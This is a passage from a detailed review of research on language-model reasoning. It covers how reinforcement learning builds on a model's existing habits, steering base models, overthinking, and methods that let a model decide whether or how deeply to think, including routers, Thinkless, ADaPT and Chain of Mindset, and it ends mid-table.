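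### Why one small model improved and another did not

Training, unlike an outline in a prompt, changes the model itself. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked what a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve its reasoning. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 except that the target varies. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

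Both models started out poor at the game and had the same training, 250 steps with four attempts per problem. Qwen began writing longer, better answers after about 30 steps and ended at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only 30%. GPT-4o-mini searched their responses for four habits: verifying results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Even before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

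Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common only if the habit appears in some of the attempts it rewards, and the explanation Gandhi and colleagues propose follows from this. Suppose a model backtracks in one attempt out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem includes backtracking is then about 0.4%, and that attempt must also succeed to be rewarded. If the model backtracks in one attempt out of ten, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

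To test this, they trained Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples included backtracking, but stayed at 30% to 35% when they contained empty reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real examples. Extra length alone therefore did not help.

Llama did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong. This makes sense if the examples only supply habits such as backtracking. A program checks every answer during reinforcement learning, so training can correct a model that backtracks and gets the wrong result, but it can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

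When the examples showed all four habits, training made backtracking and verifying more common, but setting subgoals and working backwards less common. People playing the Game of 24 also rarely set subgoals. Early in training, Qwen checked its attempts with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one solution after another without comment.

Examples from a single game might teach habits that work only there, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing Llama's general training text. They found that the four habits were uncommon even in collections of mathematical web pages, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite some of these pages as questions, thoughts and answers. This produced one set rich in the habits and another nearly free of them, each with 8.3 million tokens. After more training on the rich set, Llama improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen had, but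 it improved little after training on the other set.

This is good evidence that a model's starting habits affect what it can learn from rewards. But the final test was always Countdown, a game that suits trying things and backtracking. The models were also very small by current standards, and a larger model might backtrack enough by itself.

### Does training teach the moves or their timing?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use moves it can already make. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to reason. The team tried to improve base models' reasoning without retraining them, by using a reasoning model to decide which move they should make and when.

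The method relies on steering. As a model processes a token, its layers represent the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, shifts the model's behaviour in a particular direction:

h′ = h + c × v

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector, and c is the strength of the push. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had shown that adding such a vector could make models distilled from R1 backtrack more, and that subtracting it made them backtrack less.

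Venhoff and colleagues first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's activations, and used a language model to name the categories. For each category, they then searched for a vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written. In the combined system, the base model writes the text and the reasoning model processes it as it is written. The system intervenes only when the two models would choose different next tokens. It then uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

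The measure of success is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the combination closes, (combined − base) / (reasoning − base). The table shows the results on 500 competition problems for three reasoning models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Combined | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
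| R1-Distill | Imitating R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The combination closed an average of 76% of the gap over three sets of problems for four models of different sizes trained only by reinforcement learning. For four distilled models, the average comes to about 8% (the paper's figure of 11% seems to include QwQ). Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model to organise moves it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their search may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

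Both the choice of move and its timing mattered. In tests on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full system closed about 77% of the gap. Picking the category at random reduced this to 20–28%. Steering at random points reduced it to 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse than its base model.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering couldn't pass on the answers themselves, because the system steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens when it used these models. But the steering could still convey some knowledge of what to write, as well as the timing. With ten categories and 100 steered tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible steering sequences, and the reasoning model chooses among them while working on the same problem. The team also trained the vectors to bring the base model closer to the reasoning model's next token.

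The choice of base models also limits the conclusion. All four models trained only by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5, and in Gandhi's study the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested already backtracked and verified. The one Llama model was in the distilled group, where steering closed almost none of the gap. The claim that "base models know how to reason" may therefore be true of Qwen but much less true of Llama.

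### Rewards without human examples

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case for leaving out human templates, because it began to verify and reflect without them. The experiments with Qwen make this more plausible, since a model that sometimes checks its work can learn from rewards alone to do so more often. But they also suggest that R1-Zero needed some checking behavior to start from, probably learned from the human writing in its base model's training data, before it could learn when checking helps.

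Human templates might still be useful on problems without a checkable answer, which outcome rewards don't cover. The 2026 comparison with people found that models monitored themselves less on these problems, and the outlines helped the strongest models most on some of them. Outcome training can leave room for improvement on checkable problems too. For example, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that their small models became more accurate when told to reconsider.

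However, Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that a model can perform well without imitating someone else's traces. On the 500 competition problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had no traces to imitate, came within 2 points of the distilled model of the same size. A template can also preserve habits that a model would do better without, such as working backwards in Countdown, unless later training can remove them.

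None of these experiments trained a model on recordings of people. Claude generated Gandhi's examples, R1 generated the traces used to train the distilled models, and Li and Kargupta's outlines came from other models. Researchers could test human templates directly by training one copy of a base model on think-aloud transcripts, a second on model-written traces of the same length and a third on neither, then giving all three the same rewards. The transcripts would be awkward training material, though, because people sometimes leave out the decisive step, as Schoenfeld's professor did.

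## How can one model decide whether to think before answering?

A reasoning model that writes a long trace for every question spends much of its computation on questions that don't need it. In late 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues at Tencent asked several models what 2 plus 3 is (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, 2024). One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total. It solved the problem 13 times, using methods that included imagining objects to count, converting the numbers to binary and checking the sum by subtraction. The researchers called this overthinking. Engineers have since looked for ways to let one model answer easy questions directly and think about hard ones. This can save a lot of computation, but it requires a person or a system to judge how hard a question is before the model has worked on it.

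### How much of a trace is wasted?

Chen and colleagues found, as Kang and colleagues did later, that models rarely corrected their first answer and rechecked more on easy problems. When R1 or QwQ reached the right answer to a mathematics problem, its first solution was already right more than 92% of the time. On a set of competition problems, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.9 at the two hardest, although its responses to the hard problems were longer overall.

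To measure efficiency, they divided the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total. For 2 plus 3, this gives 39/901, or 4.3%. The measure is a little too strict because it counts every later check as waste, and a model needs some checking to be sure its first answer is right. Still, the twelve checks it made for 2 plus 3 were more than the problem needed.

Long reasoning helps more on harder problems. On grade-school word problems, R1 scored 96.4%, and an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, scored 95.8% using less than a third as many tokens. On the competition problems, R1 scored 96.4% and the ordinary model scored 86.8%. Most early work on overthinking was about mathematics, but *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) also tested models on simple questions from other fields.

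### From an on/off switch to an effort setting

The first hybrid thinking models let users decide whether the model should think before answering. In Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, users could turn thinking on and limit its length. In Alibaba's Qwen3, released that April, they could turn thinking on or off with a short command in the question. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, automated this choice in ChatGPT with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

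The leading models of late 2026 combine the two approaches. Anthropic describes thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 as always on, but the model decides when and how much to think, and the user's effort setting controls how deeply. According to the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, the default effort is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5. Developers could still switch thinking off in Opus 5 at high effort or below, but Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Fable 5 rejects any request to do so. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* claims that letting Claude decide how much to think is reliably better than setting a fixed token budget, though AWS sells access to these models.

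OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels for that model, from low to max, with no "off" level. Users who want faster or cheaper answers can also choose another model, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes as nearly as good as Astra for complex work.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the effort level affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before reporting back, as well as how much it thinks. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens to work it out. The user thus sets roughly how much effort a good result is worth, and the model decides where to apply it. This setting is much like the cost per second in theories of how people choose strategies.

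### What a good choice could save

In an invented set of 100 queries, 70 are easy, and the model always gets them right. The other 30 are hard, and the model never solves them by answering directly but solves 80% of them by thinking first. A direct answer takes 200 tokens and a thinking answer takes 5,000.

| Policy | Correct answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 70 | 20,000 |
| Always think | 94 | 500,000 |
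| Perfect router | 94 | 164,000 |
| Router that misjudges a tenth of each kind | 91.6 | 183,200 |
| Think about 34 queries chosen at random | 78.2 | 183,200 |

The perfect router saves two-thirds of the tokens without losing any answers. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, that would cut the bill from $20 to $6.56. The imperfect router has the model think about seven easy queries and answer three hard ones directly, but it is still far better than choosing at random with the same number of tokens.

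Its two kinds of mistake have different costs. Thinking about an easy query wastes 4,800 tokens. Answering a hard one directly saves 4,800 tokens but loses 0.8 correct answers on average. Suppose that p is the probability that a query is hard and that a correct answer is worth V tokens. Thinking is then worthwhile if

0.8 × p × V > 4,800

If a correct answer is worth 24,000 tokens, the router should choose thinking whenever p is above 0.25, so it should often choose thinking for queries that are probably easy.

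In *TACLer*, Lai and Nissim (2026) trained a small model to answer with or without thinking and let the user choose, partly because some people want to see full working even for a simple problem. To estimate how much a perfect choice could add, they counted a problem as solved if either mode solved it. On a 2024 mathematics competition, this gave 52.1%, compared with 42.1% with thinking and 39.6% without. This estimate overstates the value of choosing well, because two attempts are more likely to succeed than one even if both use the same mode. If each mode had an independent 40% chance on every problem, the combined figure would be 64%, even though a router would gain nothing by choosing between them.

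### Three designs on the same problems

*HRBench* compares three ways for a model to decide whether to think, using six hybrid models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model to think thoroughly about complex problems and answer simple ones directly. Another is a router design, in which the same model first classifies the problem with thinking off and at most 256 tokens, then solves it in the mode it chose.

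In the monitor design, the model starts with a direct answer and switches to thinking at a sign of trouble. One version of the monitor looks for 55 phrases, such as "wait" and "I'm not sure". Another measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is 1 bit. If one has 98% and the other 2%, H is about 0.14 bits. The model starts thinking when H rises above a threshold.

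The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always thinking. The figures in brackets show the number of tokens used, as a percentage of the number used when always thinking. None of the models had extra training for these designs. The monitor is the entropy version.

| Model | Never think | Prompt | Router | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +6.9 (53%) | +1.4 (110%) | +2.2 (93%) | +2.3 (133%) |
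| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5 (34%) | +6.7 (76%) | +3.2 (87%) | +4.9 (129%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | −11.9 (4%) | −3.5 (20%) | −7.2 (46%) | +0.4 (104%) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −24.5 (7%) | −5.2 (61%) | −12.3 (55%) | −7.6 (74%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | −3.7 (53%) | +7.3 (103%) | +1.5 (84%) | +8.4 (131%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 (1.1T) | −1.6 (27%) | +6.9 (83%) | +3.9 (83%) | +0.6 (116%) |

*HRBench* concludes that the prompt often improves accuracy while saving tokens. It did both for Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5, but for gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, the two models whose accuracy depended most on thinking, it saved tokens and reduced accuracy. The monitor usually used more tokens than always thinking, because the model generates the direct attempt as well as the thinking that replaces it.

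Always thinking was also a weak baseline for some models. On the two programming sets, Qwen3.5-9B solved about 23% of the problems when it always thought and 34% when it never did. Perhaps its long traces hit a length limit before it had written a program. The monitor reached about 38%. *HRBench* attributes this result to trying first and verifying afterwards, but most of the gain over always thinking came from starting without thinking.

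Reinforcement learning cut the number of tokens Qwen3.5-9B used in all three designs, by 65% with the router, 31% with the prompt and 23% with the monitor, while accuracy stayed within about two points. The router may have saved the most tokens because it makes a single choice, which is easier to learn from right and wrong answers than how long to think or when to step in.

A router can also choose among more than two modes. In *DynamicMind*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fast mode, a slow mode and a "normal" mode, in which it answers without special instructions. They ran each training question ten times in each mode and trained a small router to predict the mode with the highest "thinking density", defined as accuracy divided by the average number of tokens.

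This measure strongly favours short answers. Suppose the fast mode is right once in ten attempts and uses 10 tokens, while the normal mode is always right and uses 377. The fast mode has a density of 0.1/10 = 0.01 and the normal mode 1/377 = 0.0027, so the router learns to choose the fast mode even though it is usually wrong. In tests with a Llama model, the router scored 62.4% with 95 tokens per question. This saved a few tokens but added little accuracy compared with the normal mode alone, which scored 62.0% with 116. The slow mode scored 67.6% with 408.

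### Why a model can collapse into one mode

Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach the model itself to choose. The obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a charge for every token:

R = C − λT

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, T is the number of tokens, and λ is the charge per token. With λ = 0.0001, the invented queries earn these rewards on average:

| Queries | Direct answer | Thinking |
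|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Hard | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| All 100 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A model that can tell easy queries from hard ones gets the most reward by thinking only about the hard ones. Early in training, it may not be able to tell them apart. Direct answers then get more reward on average, so training makes them more common on every query. Once thinking is rare, rewards can hardly make it common again, just as they couldn't teach the small Llama model to backtrack when it almost never did so. If the penalty for thinking is below 0.00005, thinking gets more reward on average, and direct answers can become rare instead.

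In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) found another cause in the training algorithm. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model starts each response with a special token that selects short or long reasoning. The usual algorithm averages the training signal over all tokens in a response, so the selecting token gets a weight of 1/201 in a response with 200 further tokens and 1/5,001 in one with 5,000. Training can therefore strengthen the choice of a short answer about 25 times as fast as the choice of a long one. After 120 training steps in their experiment, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses the model wrote per step were long.

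To remedy this, they give the selecting token a fixed weight regardless of response length, and they replace the per-token penalty with a fixed deduction, γ. A correct direct answer receives a reward of 1, a correct answer after thinking receives 1 − γ, and any wrong answer receives −1. If γ were 0.2 and thinking led to a correct answer 80% of the time, its average reward would be 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44. Direct answers would have to be right 72% of the time to match that.

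With this remedy, the model first used long reasoning more, because long reasoning was more accurate, and then less as its direct answers improved. When Fang and colleagues made the weight 500 times larger, the model chose modes too early. It sent queries to long reasoning because training had not yet had time to improve its poor direct answers.

Thinkless used long reasoning for 13% of grade-school problems, 52% of harder competition problems and all the problems in a very hard competition. Compared with the model it started from, its accuracy was 0.7 points higher on the grade-school problems and 4.2 points lower on the harder ones. On the very hard competition, it was nearly as accurate as that model (27.3% against 28.0%) and used 7,099 tokens per problem instead of 18,063. Because it used long reasoning on every problem in that competition, the reduction came from shorter reasoning rather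 than from choosing when to think.

### Comparing both modes on the same question

*Switch-Reasoner*, where the model calls thinking as if it were a tool, prevents collapse by adjusting the rewards. After each batch of training responses, a controller compares how often the model used each mode and how accurate each was. If direct answers were more accurate but rare, the controller reduces the reward for thinking in the next batch. It does the reverse if thinking was more accurate and the model overused direct answers. It also adjusts the rewards when either mode has almost disappeared.

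This does not show which questions need thinking, so for each training question, the system also forces the model to answer several times in each mode. If thinking succeeds clearly more often, the system adds a bonus for choosing it and a penalty for answering directly. If direct answers are reliable and thinking does worse, the system reverses the bonus and penalty. When the comparison is unclear, it adds neither. These extra attempts require more computation, but they give the model evidence about both modes even on questions where it would normally use only one.

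In tests on 11 kinds of task with images, the smaller of two models scored 71.6 overall while thinking 52% of the time, compared with 70.7 when it always thought and 65.0 when it never did. The larger model scored 72.2 while thinking 38% of the time and 71.9 when it always thought, a difference too small to mean much. The reduction in thinking is more convincing than the gains in accuracy.

*ADaPT* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that penalizing length also penalizes good reasoning. Suppose the model writes two correct answers, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 5,000. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus 0.0001 per token, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. The longer answer falls below the average of 0.7, so training makes every step in it less likely, even though it is correct. This may be partly why training for shorter traces also removed many of the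 models' checks.

In ADaPT, the reward for efficiency therefore applies only to the first token of a response, which selects the mode. Later tokens are rewarded only for correctness. The extra reward for choosing to think is

r = −[α(A_d − γ) + (1 − α)(A_d − A_t)]

A_d and A_t are the model's accuracy on the question with direct answers and with thinking, γ is the accuracy that direct answers should reach, and α sets the balance between the two parts. In this example, α and γ are both 0.5. On an easy query from the invented set, both accuracies are 1, so r is −0.25 and training discourages thinking. On a hard one, A_d is 0 and A_t is 0.8, so r is 0.65 and training encourages thinking. Half of the training attempts have to start in each mode to keep either from disappearing.

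If neither mode ever succeeds on a question, the formula gives an r of 0.25, so training encourages the model to think about it anyway. A person who had failed at similar problems many times might reasonably give up sooner.

The ADaPT model with 7 billion parameters averaged 62.7% accuracy with 1,031 tokens, compared with 63.3% and 1,540 tokens for a model of the same size given ordinary training for correctness. When Li and colleagues forced the ADaPT model to think every time, it scored 63.7%, so learning to answer directly had not damaged its longer reasoning. On commonsense questions, it scored higher when it could choose whether to think (86.7%) than when it always thought (83.5%). Developers can also make the trained model think more or less readily without retraining it.

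All three systems lost accuracy on difficult mathematics. Switch-Reasoner's smaller model scored 67.2 when it could choose whether to think, while its counterpart that always thought scored 71.9. ADaPT scored 35.8% on olympiad problems when it could choose and 40.2% when forced to think. Thinkless lost 4.2 points on competition problems. The models apparently answered too many hard questions directly, which is a worse mistake than thinking unnecessarily if correct answers are valuable.

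### When "no thinking" still contains thinking

Choosing between modes saves little if the modes are too similar. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Path-Lock Expert* that hybrid models often keep reasoning after the user turns thinking off. In one example, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning trace empty, then wrote "Wait" in its answer, began correcting itself and still got a geometry problem wrong. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens per answer with thinking off and 16,466 with it on, while an ordinary Qwen model averaged 1,729. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B's answers contained almost no words such as "wait", so the continued reasoning showed mainly in their length.

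Leaks like this would reduce the savings in the invented case. If direct answers took 1,500 tokens instead of 200, the perfect router would need 255,000 tokens and would save about half, rather than two-thirds, of the tokens used by always thinking. The "never think" results in HRBench may also include some of this hidden reasoning, since Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens on competition problems with thinking off.

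Wang and colleagues suspect that the modes interfere because they share the same parameters. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes attention's output at each position. Their Path-Lock Expert has two copies of the feed-forward part, one for each mode, and the user's setting determines which copy the model uses for the whole response. Each copy is trained only on examples of its own mode, while the shared attention is trained on both. The model does no more computation per token than a model with a single copy, and it needs about a third fewer parameters than two separate models.

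They compared this design with an undivided model trained from the same starting point to use both modes. On the 2024 competition with thinking off, Path-Lock Expert reduced the average answer from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and the number of reflective words from 6.01 to 0.35. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%, and accuracy with thinking on hardly changed.

The separation is incomplete, since 4,101 tokens is still long for a direct answer. In a version based on an older Qwen model, answers to graduate-level science questions contained no reflective words but grew from 2,910 tokens to 3,857. A model that no longer writes "wait" in its answer may therefore still be working through the problem. Some of that work may be useful. In TACLer, answers to competition problems averaged 6,056 tokens without a trace and 6,868 with one, and both modes were considerably more accurate than the original model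 with thinking on.

### Do routers doubt as people do?

People usually start to doubt an answer after it has come to mind. The monitor in HRBench is the design most like this, because it also begins with a quick answer and intervenes when uncertainty passes a threshold. With only two options, entropy is greatest when they are equally strong, as is uncertainty in De Neys's model.

But De Neys's measure compares answers, while entropy compares next tokens. A model that could continue with either "so" or "therefore" has high entropy even if it would give the same answer either way. And if it could answer either 5 cents or 10 cents, the entropy may not reflect this until it is about to write the price. Having the language model answer directly several times, and start thinking if the answers differ, would match De Neys's model more closely. With the invented numbers, five direct answers would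 take 1,000 tokens, still far fewer than 5,000.

A monitor can miss a confident mistake because a wrong answer with low entropy doesn't trigger it, much as people can feel sure that the answer is 10 cents. A monitor that looks for hesitant phrases will also find fewer of them if developers succeed in removing reflection from direct answers, as Path-Lock Expert is designed to do.

Switch-Reasoner and ADaPT learn from how well each mode did on the same training questions, so they don't depend on doubt in this way. This is more like how people learn from experience which strategy to use. A model trained like this could learn to think about problems like the bat-and-ball problem because its direct answers had often been wrong, even if it was confident in them.

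Such experience has to come from the model that will answer, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Fang and colleagues tested a separate router, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters that rated difficulty from the question alone. It chose thinking for only 47% of the problems in the very hard competition, with an accuracy of 16.7%. Thinkless, which had learned from its own successes and failures, chose thinking for all of them, with an accuracy of 27.3%.

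## Does switching between kinds of thinking within one problem improve a model?

Step-level switching chooses a kind of thinking at each step so that it can respond to what the model finds along the way. A system that decides only at the start whether the model should think cannot do this. Two step-level systems from February 2026, Chain of Mindset and CogRouter, beat the same models without switching. But part of Chain of Mindset's gain seems to come from keeping irrelevant text away from the model, and CogRouter owes much to training on the tasks themselves. A different approach divides planning, execution and checking among separate components, but at equal cost it often does no better than one strong model.

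### Choosing a method once

The older alternative is to choose one method before starting and keep to it. *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Meta-Reasoning Prompting. GPT-4 read descriptions of seven prompting methods, rated each from 1 to 7 for the question at hand, and answered with the highest-rated one. For the Game of 24 with 1, 2, 4 and 7, it gave ordinary chain of thought a 3, because that method follows a single line of reasoning, and Tree of Thoughts a 6. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several next steps, evaluates them and continues from the best.

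Meta-Reasoning Prompting came first on none of the seven tasks and second on four, but it did badly on none. Gao and colleagues give its average score as 0.772, but the seven scores they list average 0.731. By the same calculation, Tree of Thoughts, the best single method, averages 0.695. Using the best method for each task would have averaged 0.776, so the model's own choices achieved a little under half of the possible gain over Tree of Thoughts. With the weaker GPT-3.5, letting the model choose was worse than always using one of the other methods (0.492 against 0.521).

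Some theories of human strategy choice have the same structure. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) restates psychological theories in a form that engineers can use. It describes a reasoner who picks a strategy based on the features of a problem, runs it to completion and learns only between problems. This omits the switching within a problem that Ardiale and Lemaire saw when they let children change their rounding method after one second. A model built this way would also be unable to change its method when the first few steps showed that it was a poor choice.

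### A controller, four kinds of thinking and a filter

Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Mindset*, let a model choose again after every step. Their system needs no training, because it consists of prompts that give one model several roles. A controller reads the problem and writes a short plan that says which kinds of thinking to use, but it is not supposed to solve anything itself. It can call on four modules:

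- The spatial module sends a description to an image generator and gets back a picture or diagram.
- The convergent module reasons carefully about one narrow question.
- The divergent module proposes two to five approaches and examines each in a separate call to the model.
- The algorithmic module writes and runs Python code, with up to two attempts at repair.

Each module works without seeing the whole history. A filter, which Jiang and colleagues call the Context Gate, first picks out the facts and images that the module needs for its task. When the module has finished, the filter reduces the output to a short summary. The controller writes down what it takes from the summary, then continues with the plan or changes it. Formally, the choice at step t is

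mₜ = π(q, H₍<ₜ₎)

where q is the problem, H₍<ₜ₎ is everything that has happened before step t, and π is the rule for choosing the next mode, m. In Meta-Reasoning Prompting, the choice depends on q alone.

One test problem is to work out how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were the head of a body. The controller planned to use spatial, then convergent, then algorithmic thinking. The spatial module produced a diagram of a body about 7.5 heads tall, with arms about 3.5 times the size of the head. The controller then flagged that "size" could mean the radius or the diameter, and passed the choice to the convergent module, which selected the radius, 696,340 km. The algorithmic module multiplied this by 3.5 and got 2,437,190 km.

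Jiang and colleagues present this as a case where switching resolved an ambiguity, but the model resolved it incorrectly. A body 7.5 heads tall is 7.5 times the head's full height, which for a sphere is its diameter, so the arms should be about 4.87 million km long. (The arm length of 3.5 heads also looks a little high. The diagram's notes make the arm span equal to the body's height, so two such arms would leave only half a head for the width of the shoulders.) A factor of two matters little in a rough estimate. Still, the controller switched at the right moment and gave the module the right question, and the answer was wrong because the module reasoned badly. None of the four modules is designed to check another's work.

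A second case went better. The problem was to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The convergent module translated this into algebra as the condition that b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The controller had planned to test bases by computer next, but switched to simplifying the condition instead. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56. This gives b = 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. Following the original plan and testing bases would have given the same answer, though less elegantly.

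In a third case, a geometry problem with five possible answers, the convergent module arrived at an angle of 44 degrees. Because 44 was not one of the options, the controller switched to divergent thinking, which produced a different principle and the correct answer of 11. The list of options gave the controller feedback, as the screen did for players of ARC-AGI-3. The controller would not have had this sign that 44 was wrong if the question had been open-ended.

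### How much of the gain comes from switching?

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on six sets of problems in mathematics, estimation, programming, science, visual mathematics and mazes. With Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, it averaged 63.28%, compared with 58.32% for Meta-Reasoning Prompting, the best of the other methods, and 57.41% for the prompt "Let's think step by step". With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system averaged 52.41% and Meta-Reasoning Prompting averaged 47.69%.

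The average gives each set equal weight, although one has 30 problems and another 557. On the set of 30, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the system solved 22 problems. ReAct, a standard design in which a model alternates between writing a thought and using a tool, solved 19, and Meta-Reasoning Prompting solved 18. The advertised 10-point lead on AIME over the next best method is a difference of three problems, and with 30 problems a score of around 65% has a standard error of about 9 points. The four-problem gap between the system and Meta-Reasoning Prompting on AIME accounts for nearly half of the system's overall lead over that method. If every problem counts equally, the overall lead shrinks from 5.0 points to about 3.3.

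ReAct had the same code runner and image generator but averaged only 56.42%, so the tools don't explain the lead. Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause by running ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time. The table shows the results with Qwen and the number of AIME problems, out of 30, on which the full system used each part.

| Part removed | Average | AIME problems solved | AIME problems where the full system used it |
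|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.28% | 22 | – |
| Algorithmic | 60.76% | 21 | 13 |
| Convergent | 59.52% | 18 | 20 |
| Spatial | 58.25% | 21 | 7 |
| Divergent | 58.10% | 17 | 3 |
| Filter | 55.04% | 16 | All with a call |

Removing the filter did more harm than removing any kind of thinking. Without the filter, the system used 87% more tokens and scored lower than the same model answering directly (56.46%), even though the controller could still switch among all four modules. Switching alone was therefore not enough to help, and it may have hurt in a cluttered context.

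The losses from removing single modules are hard to interpret. Without divergent thinking, the system solved five fewer AIME problems, but the full system had used divergent thinking on only three. At least two of the five losses must have another cause, such as chance or a change in how the controller plans when it has fewer options. The reported average implies that removing divergent thinking also lowered accuracy on the mazes by 4.5 points, though the full system never used it on a maze. Removing spatial thinking lowered the programming score by 4.9 points, though the full system used it on only 2.2% of those problems. If removing an unused module can lower accuracy by 4 or 5 points, a loss of that size on one set of problems is weak evidence of what the module contributes.

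A more informative test would keep the filter and the separate calls but replace the four modules with a single general one, or have the controller choose among the four at random. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from breaking the problem into small questions with clean contexts, and the kinds of thinking would hardly matter. Jiang and colleagues ran neither test. They also didn't compare the system with a simple method that used the same number of tokens. The system used 28,400 tokens per problem on average, enough for the model to answer several times and take the most common answer.

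Also, neither base model was a trained reasoning model. A controller may add less to a model that already switches by itself.

Choosing at every step also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Meta-Reasoner, a 2025 system by Yuan Sui and colleagues, decides as it works whether to continue, backtrack or start again, and learns from the results which decisions tend to work. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it averaged 37.25%, far below direct answering, while using 49,700 tokens per problem. They had to rebuild it from its description because no code was public, so the low score may partly be due to their version. Their version also made a tenth of its decisions at random to keep learning. Over ten decisions, that gives a 65% chance of at least one random choice, which could easily make the system abandon a sound line of reasoning.

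### Do people think in these four modes?

Jiang and colleagues say that their four modes are "grounded in foundational cognitive science research". Think-aloud recordings directly show that people change how they work as a problem develops, but there is much less support for choosing these particular four modes. One main source is Joy Paul Guilford's 1967 book on intelligence, which popularized the distinction between convergent and divergent thinking. Guilford was classifying abilities that differ from person to person, and someone can be good at both kinds of thinking without switching between them at identifiable moments in a proof.

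Jiang and colleagues cite Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* for the claim that people combine such modes within a problem. But Newell and Simon describe problem solving as a search, which they don't divide into four mindsets. Jiang and colleagues also treat algorithmic thinking as something computers add to the human modes, although schoolchildren follow an algorithm whenever they do long multiplication.

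Schoenfeld's episodes only partly match these modules. Divergent thinking roughly matches exploring, convergent thinking matches analysing, and algorithmic thinking is one way of implementing. The controller handles planning and monitoring. No module is dedicated to verifying, which Schoenfeld's professor did before moving on. *Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that is closer to the recordings. At each step, it can make the model reflect on earlier steps, explore, break the question into smaller ones, summarise, recall something relevant or continue. It does this by inserting a sentence such as "Wait, let me think if there anything missing".

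Chain of Mindset may still be a good design, since an image generator and a Python interpreter can be useful to a model whether or not people have corresponding modes. But the psychology gives no reason to prefer these four modules to some other set, so the case for them has to rest on the ablations.

### Choosing how deeply to think before each action

Long tasks give step-level switching more room to help, because many of their steps are routine. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. After opening a bathroom door, it hardly needs to deliberate about walking through. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Slow*, trained agents to choose one of four depths before every action. Their system, CogRouter, has these levels:

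| Level | What the model writes before acting |
|---|---|
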